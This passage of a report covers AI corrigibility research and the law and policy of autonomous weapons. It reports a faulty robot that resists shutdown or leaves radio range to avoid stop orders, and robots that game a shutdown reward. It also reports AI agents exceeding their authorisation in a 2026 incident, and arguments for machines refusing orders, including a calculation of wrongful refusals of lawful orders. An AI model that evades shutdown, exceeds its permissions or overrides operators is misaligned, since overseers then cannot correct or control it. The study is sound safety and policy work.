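Milli and colleagues also proposed that the robot obey all orders for an initial period while it tests whether its model can explain them. In their simulation, this period lasted ten orders. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. Overall, they advised that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow but err on the side of obedience for now.

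Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that robots need protection from a wider range of programming errors. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot pursues human preferences that it has to learn. In Carey's example, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error that makes it treat a harmful result as a good one. In half of those cases, its choice loses 50 points, which is an average loss of 2.5 points over all cases, while the most the human can ever gain is 2. Letting the human order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would lose points.

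If programmers hard-code the shutdown, so that the robot obeys the order whatever its score, the human can gain 0.9 points on average. The robot works in 90 per cent of cases and earns 1 point in each, and in the rest the human stops it before it does harm. Carey therefore prefers safeguards that rely on one small, verified piece of software over those that require the whole model of human preferences to be right.

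A hard-coded shutdown still fails if the robot can avoid receiving the order, and a robot with a faulty score might gain by driving out of radio range. If the robot is rewarded for shutting down, even a working robot may shut down to collect the reward. Carey also considered a reward exactly equal to what the robot expected to gain by continuing, but then even a tiny gain from avoiding the order gave it a reason to do so. A robot team therefore needs a rule about staying where orders can arrive, in addition to the rule about orders.

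Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, trained a machine and its human overseer to cooperate. At each step, the machine either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or checks. The human can't intervene unless the machine asks, so safety depends entirely on the machine learning to ask. If designers choose rewards that meet certain conditions, including one that makes asking a burden, a local change that makes the machine more independent and benefits it cannot make the human worse off.

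In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the machine learned to ask when it approached danger. The simulated human was not given the goal and picked a random action that avoided the lava, yet the machine reached its goal without a safety violation. Training also reduced violations in a test where language models used software tools for tasks such as giving the right guests access to a smart lock, with a second model playing the human.

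These results show that if the training score counts the harm, training can teach a machine to ask. In several tests in 2026, AI software agents (not robots) went beyond what they were authorised to do. One test led to an attack on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its own agents in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### Arkin's robot that refuses unlawful orders

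Obedience can also cause harm when the order is wrong. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe, and that people should be able to override some of its refusals but not all. In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say no*, a robotics laboratory describes a robot that would stab a chef if it kept walking forward with a knife. The laboratory has begun to develop controls that infer a command's consequences and reject the command if it breaks an ethical principle. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a similar procedure by Briggs and Scheutz, which also lets the robot explain its refusal.

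Ronald Arkin applies this idea to armed robots, which he thinks should refuse unlawful orders to attack. According to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of his 2009 book, a robot may attack only if the rules of engagement require the attack and no law of war forbids it. Arkin expects robots that follow such rules to avoid atrocities and harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. He, Ulam and Duncan designed the ethical governor to enforce these rules.

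The operator makes the final decision in this design and can use a "positive override" if the robot refuses to fire. The system then sends a message to military lawyers for review, which Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks. However, a commander determined to commit a massacre can still order one. The review is a deterrent only if the lawyers read the messages and their superiors act on them.

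Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, would have robots refuse more orders than Arkin would. Their future robot would reject an order that complies with the law of war if the robot detected human error behind the order, including motives such as revenge. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019, so the comparison also shows the danger of a machine wrongly overruling a person.

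It is also hard to decide which orders a robot should refuse. Grimal and Pollard note that American soldiers may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. They cite the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy, who argues that a soldier who disobeys an unlawful order must exercise agency and nuanced reasoning. This is a strong objection to a robot that is supposed to detect revenge, but a weaker one to a governor that only blocks attacks on marked hospitals.

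Most of the orders that even a fairly accurate robot refuses could be lawful. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 orders to fire are unlawful, and the robot refuses 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It would prevent 4 unlawful attacks and wrongly refuse about 50 lawful orders, so 93 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. Soldiers might then override it by habit, and some refusals could leave them undefended under fire. *Robots and Respect* reviews two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. Some critics of autonomous weapons object to ethical governors altogether, arguing that they mainly make developing robots that kill look respectable.

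Arkin's proposal can be reconciled with the off-switch game because refusing to fire is different from refusing to stop. Designers could let a robot reject orders to use force while making it obey every order to stop. An attack would then happen only if the operator approved it and the robot's software permitted it. This arrangement suits decisions where doing nothing is fairly safe, but it gives less protection when stopping is dangerous, as when a robot is holding a fire door open for people to escape.

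## Armed robots and the human decision in law, policy and war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, affects which decisions armed robots may make alone. It imposes duties on those who attack but has no rule about when a robot must ask its operator, so armed forces have to work out which decisions a person must make to fulfil those duties.

### The duties in an attack

The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, News, 2026). The main written source of these duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but its military manual contains similar duties.

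Distinction means attackers may aim only at military objectives, such as tanks, at combatants, and at civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. They must spare combatants who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, Protocol I requires them to treat that person as one. A label such as "man with a rifle" therefore does not justify an attack on the farmer, however high the camera software's confidence score.

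Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. A tank about to overrun a platoon justifies more risk to civilians than the same tank parked without fuel. A robot could count the people beside the tank correctly and still be unable to assess how much the tank matters to the battle.

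Precaution covers the steps needed to meet the other two duties. For aircrews, the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* lists four: verify the target, choose a method that minimises incidental harm, assess proportionality, and cancel or suspend the attack if new information casts doubt on it. The last step means the duty continues after someone has decided to attack.

Protocol I addresses these precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed that humans must remain responsible for autonomous weapons because nobody can hold a machine to account. The United States accepts that the law binds people but concludes that a weapon need not make legal judgements. The person who uses it must judge beforehand that the attack will be lawful,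 possibly well before the weapon finds a target.

The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to reconcile with such early judgement. The duty applies when it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, which cannot happen if nobody is watching. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that attackers only have to act on what they learn. Critics can answer that attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and that they fail to do so if they send a weapon that can neither recognise a surrender nor report one. The critics' argument is strongest when the attackers could have kept a link to the weapon. Jamming may make a link infeasible, but the attackers can often still use another weapon or not attack.

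### Approving a strike, a type of target or an area

Approval of each strike fits these duties most easily. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* argues that commanders can satisfy the duty of precaution by using Lattice, command software from the American arms company Anduril, to confirm the target and estimate incidental harm before they approve an engagement. That is plausible as long as the software's display contains the relevant facts and the commander has enough time to check them.

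Advance authorisation replaces this approval with permission for a class of actions within a set place and period. If a commander permits attacks on any enemy tank, the question of distinction is mostly settled before launch, because an enemy tank is nearly always a military objective. Proportionality still depends on what is near the tank when the drone finds it.

Permission to attack a type of person is much harder to defend, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on this point. A combatant may surrender or be wounded, civilians may enter the area, and the weapon may meet a situation nobody anticipated.

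Before permitting attacks on everything in an area, a commander needs good reason to believe that only lawful targets are there. A commander might have this at sea or in an evacuated strip of a front line, but would rarely have it in a town. Protocol I also forbids attackers to treat separate military objectives among civilians as one large target.

That knowledge is also more likely to become outdated if the area is larger or the period is longer. Suppose civilians enter an area of ten square kilometres once every ten hours on average, at random times. The chance that some arrive is about 10 per cent during a one-hour mission and 91 per cent during a 24-hour mission. If the area is ten times as large, with the same rate of arrivals per square kilometre, the chance is 63 per cent in the first hour.

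Advance authorisation can therefore meet the duties when the type of target, the area and the period are all narrow enough for a person to predict what the weapon will encounter. One of these limits alone is generally not enough.

### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

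This does not require a human to approve each attack. The United States has told other governments that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. That judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so a commander who sets narrow limits for a drone and then launches it may have exercised enough.

The directive does require autonomous weapons to defer to the operator in some cases. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This rule applies when a drone's software detects that it has run out of time or left the permitted area. It does not require the drone to get the operator's input about a person inside that area whose status is unclear.

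A stricter rule applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator, it must not select new targets by itself. A drone may keep following a tank that its operator marked before the jamming began, but it may not switch to a better target. The department can still approve a drone that switches targets, but as an autonomous weapon.

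Such approval normally requires senior officials to review the weapon before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in an urgent case. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without a new law.

American plans became more ambitious in 2026. The budget proposal for 2027 included $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Reader.gr's *Ανησυχία για τα AI drones*. The article also reports former CIA director David Petraeus's view that the United States has no doctrine for autonomous formations. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes a push for fully autonomous weapons and quotes a senior special operations officer's warning that AI must "deliver violence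 only where we intend it". Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. The 2023 wording already permits autonomous weapons, so none of this required changing it.

### Britain, China, Russia and the Red Cross

Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Reader.gr reports that this can include controlling a system by setting its operating parameters, so Britain, like the United States, left room for people to authorise attacks in advance.

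Some British officials now want human involvement to be optional, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said a human must be in the loop but forces must be able to remove the human when necessary. One official told the newspaper that Britain's adversaries would not care about keeping a human in the loop. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that by October a new government had "doubled down on its ambitions" for military AI.

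China has proposed a narrow ban in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper lists five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, no human controls them at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. It treats autonomous weapons that remain under human control as acceptable. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would still allow a drone that nobody can recall, as long as it did not learn during its mission.

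Russia has long argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, gave a personal view in RTVI's *«Нашелся крайний»*. He accepts the principle that a person should decide, and mentions proposals to have a person approve every strike or to have a button that stops the drone. But he thinks swarm tactics are pushing people out of the decision. He also expects AI to follow the law of war better than people have, and points out that people break it in every conflict.

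The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Since 2021 it has recommended human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It does not demand separate approval for every shot at an incoming missile. It differs from the military powers mainly in that it would not let any commander authorise a machine in advance to select people as targets.

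### Omand's change of mind

In 2014 a commission chaired by David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that programmers could not make autonomous weapons distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality in ground operations, as the law requires. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from remarks he made in June 2026, Omand writes that recent AI has changed his mind.

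Omand now favours keeping humans on the loop and having them set the rules in advance. He argues that hypersonic missiles, jamming and drone swarms leave too little time for a person to approve each response. Commanders would assign weights to considerations such as military effect, civilian casualties, confidence in the intelligence and the urgency of acting. The software would choose the action that scores best under those weights, and the commander who set them would answer for any wrong decision it made.

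The main advantage he claims is that the weights would be explicit and logged. Investigators could examine them afterwards and commanders could improve them, whereas nobody can reliably reconstruct what a soldier weighed in three seconds under fire. This is a benefit, but the record would not show whether the software perceived the scene correctly.

Suppose a commander values a target at 10 points and sets a penalty of 50 for each expected civilian death. If the software estimates 0.1 deaths, the penalty is 5, which is less than the target's value, so it attacks. But if it failed to detect a bystander who is certain to die, the correct estimate is 1.1 deaths and the penalty should have been 55. Anyone reading the log would see that the software followed the commander's weights exactly. The commander would then answer for an error that better weights would not have prevented.

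Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position irrational and dangerous. Cole argues that AI only processes data and cannot tell combatants from civilians or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Omand expects advanced AI to make fewer errors than people, but offers no measurements of how well any system performs these tasks. He acknowledges that some settings are easier than others, and contrasts a tethered mine in a declared minefield at sea with an autonomous weapon in a crowded city.

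Omand also calls his proposal necessary because, he says, Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force without a human in the loop, but he gives no source. Ukrainian investigators have since presented some evidence about Russia, from a drone that was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 when it hit a wall. The wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports the investigators' claim that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

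Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia computer module with readable object-recognition code. The code shows that the drone could recognise objects, but does not by itself rule out that an operator selected the petrol station. The three people died because the drone crashed on its way there, so their deaths provide little evidence about how it chose targets.

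### Who answers for a swarm

Responsibility is harder to assign when several drones decide together. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that responsibility depends partly on the rule that combines the drones' separate readings into one action. Engineers and commanders choose this rule before the swarm flies. If the rule never requires a human decision, investigators cannot find one afterwards.

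Oktenli describes three arrangements of drones. In a small group that attacks only when every drone's own targeting threshold is met, the record contains a clear chain of confirmations. In a large operation that succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, responsibility is spread across the group, and no single drone's behaviour shows whether the attack was lawful. When one drone leads and the others follow, the decision is easy to locate, but anyone who deceives the leader misdirects them all. In this arrangement, the person who set the leader's parameters needs to have understood what the followers would do.

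The choice also changes how often the swarm makes mistakes. Suppose five drones look at a vehicle. Each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking an ambulance for an armoured carrier and a 90 per cent chance of recognising a real carrier, and their errors are independent. In this example, a majority vote represents the arrangement that depends on the group.

| Rule for attacking | Chance of attacking the ambulance | Chance of attacking the real carrier |
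|---|---|---|
| All five drones agree | 0.001% | 59% |
| At least three agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| The leader decides | 10% | 90% |

Requiring unanimity protects the ambulance best but misses four in ten real targets, so a commander who wants to hit more targets would probably choose the vote. If the drones run identical software, both group rules are less safe than they appear from these numbers.

Oktenli considers accountability relatively easy in the unanimous group because the group explicitly records human confirmations. That holds if a pilot confirms each drone's target. If software thresholds produce the confirmations, five confirmations involve no more human judgement than one. Someone still chose the thresholds and launched the group, but the record of the attack does not show either decision.

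He recommends that states examine the combining rule in the legal review that Protocol I already requires for new weapons. The reviewer should be able to identify where a person exercises judgement in each mode of operation. He also wants records that nobody can alter, showing when the sensors disagreed and whether the swarm changed its assessment. He would require armed forces to protect the data going into these records as well, because an enemy who slowly corrupts the swarm's shared picture could leave them orderly but wrong.

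The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever rule the drones follow. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder, because it generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. A programmer who had the drones decide by majority vote and a commander who trusted that vote may both have acted carefully, even though the swarm destroyed an ambulance.

### The test near Bakhmut

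On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published Matthew Sparkes's report "Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time". His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who had supplied the technology for a test two years earlier and described it at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy. Kokhanovskyy said the test had not led to wider use.

A Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called Terminator mode, in which an AI model searched a defined area and attacked what it found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The operators received no video and could not intervene.

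The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Kokhanovskyy said the targets included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the number of soldiers as two, which is more precise than what he said.

The deaths were inferred from that inspection. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that no recording of the attacks exists and that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test. The public account therefore depends on the word of a man who sells drones and was not there in charge. It does not establish whether other weapons had killed the soldiers, what the AI model recognised, or whether anyone tried to surrender. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* calls it the clearest public account of such killings, with the appropriate caveat "if accurate".

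It is also uncertain whether these killings would have been the first. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopter had attacked autonomously in Libya, but did not confirm any deaths.

Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy said the ban was why Ukraine had not used the technology widely, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose regiment took no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control. The accounts do not explain how the test fitted the ban.

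If the account is accurate, the drones did not defer to anyone. The unit made the last human decision when it launched them with permission to attack anything in a certain area. The software could detect an ambiguous case only if its designers had provided for it, and even then it had no way to refer the case to an operator. The operators learned what the drones had hit only from the later inspection.

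Whether such a mission is lawful depends mainly on what the commander knew before launch. If reconnaissance had shown only Russian positions in the area, the commander could have made a reasonable judgement about distinction. But permission to attack everything makes no exception for a wounded soldier, or for a civilian who arrives during the ten-minute flight. Narrower permission, for instance to attack only moving military vehicles, would have reduced both risks.

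Defenders could, with some justification, compare the test with an artillery barrage, since nobody can recall a barrage either and commanders lawfully fire at positions they cannot see. However, a gunner chooses where each shell should land, while the drones chose their own targets within the area. In *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, the ICRC similarly contrasts unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet on a distinct trajectory.

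### The Geneva talks of 2026

The Bakhmut report came out five months before a conference that could have begun negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. The members of the CCW had discussed these weapons for more than a decade, most recently in a group of governmental experts. In September 2026 the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle the instrument's legal status. The campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) thought these elements were enough of a basis to negotiate a treaty within a year.

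The group argued for years over the words "judgement" and "control". The United States prefers "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch. "Control" suggests that someone can still affect the weapon after launch, which was impossible in the Bakhmut test. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which each side could interpret in its own way.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Reuters figures cited by Khaama Press. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol.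 Ukraine has more reason than most states to want these weapons, so its position suggests that military need does not always lead a state to reject a treaty.

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so one country can block the other 127. Stanciuc, relaying reports by Politico and NPR, writes that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers, including the European Union, and prevented formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

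Delegates reached an agreement early on 21 November. They will "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and the experts will report in 2028. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, reported that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the decision does not commit anyone to one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

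### The dispute over a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that general duties leave too much to each state. British and American policies both refer to appropriate human involvement, but neither clearly requires a person to approve a strike, and a government can loosen its policy whenever an enemy seems to be ahead. A treaty could set common limits on what the weapons may target and on where and for how long they may operate, and make those limits harder to abandon under pressure. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons.

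Supporters also worry about who would correct the machine's mistakes. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where no human can act as a safeguard. This is the strongest practical reason for prohibiting some uses outright, since a robot required to ask for help could not reach anyone in those places.

The United States and Russia have long maintained that the existing law of war is enough. Oktenli partly agrees. He thinks the law does not need rewriting, but he wants stricter reviews and says states must apply the law earlier, when they decide how a swarm will work. Opponents of a ban can also argue that it might prevent weapons that would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. This would be a good argument if tests in realistic conditions supported it, but neither Omand nor Kozyulin cites any such tests.

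The need for speed is a stronger argument for autonomy in some weapons than in others. Omand imagines a British or French warship with only seconds to stop a drone swarm. The crew probably could not approve each shot, but they would be shooting at drones, and the ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that target people. A treaty along those lines could allow the warship to defend itself while banning drones that hunt soldiers in a trench.

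Verification is a more serious problem. A drone that tracks a tank its operator marked can carry the same camera and computer as one that chooses the tank itself, and a software update could turn the first into the second. Inspectors would need access to software and mission records to establish whether the operator or the drone selected a target. A state that expected its enemy to cheat might therefore refuse to sign a treaty, or prepare to cheat as well.

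Treaty supporters could leave the CCW to avoid the consensus rule. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a majority. Governments also went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but most of the world's states did give up the weapon. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave if they came to believe that waiting for a human decision would make them lose a war.
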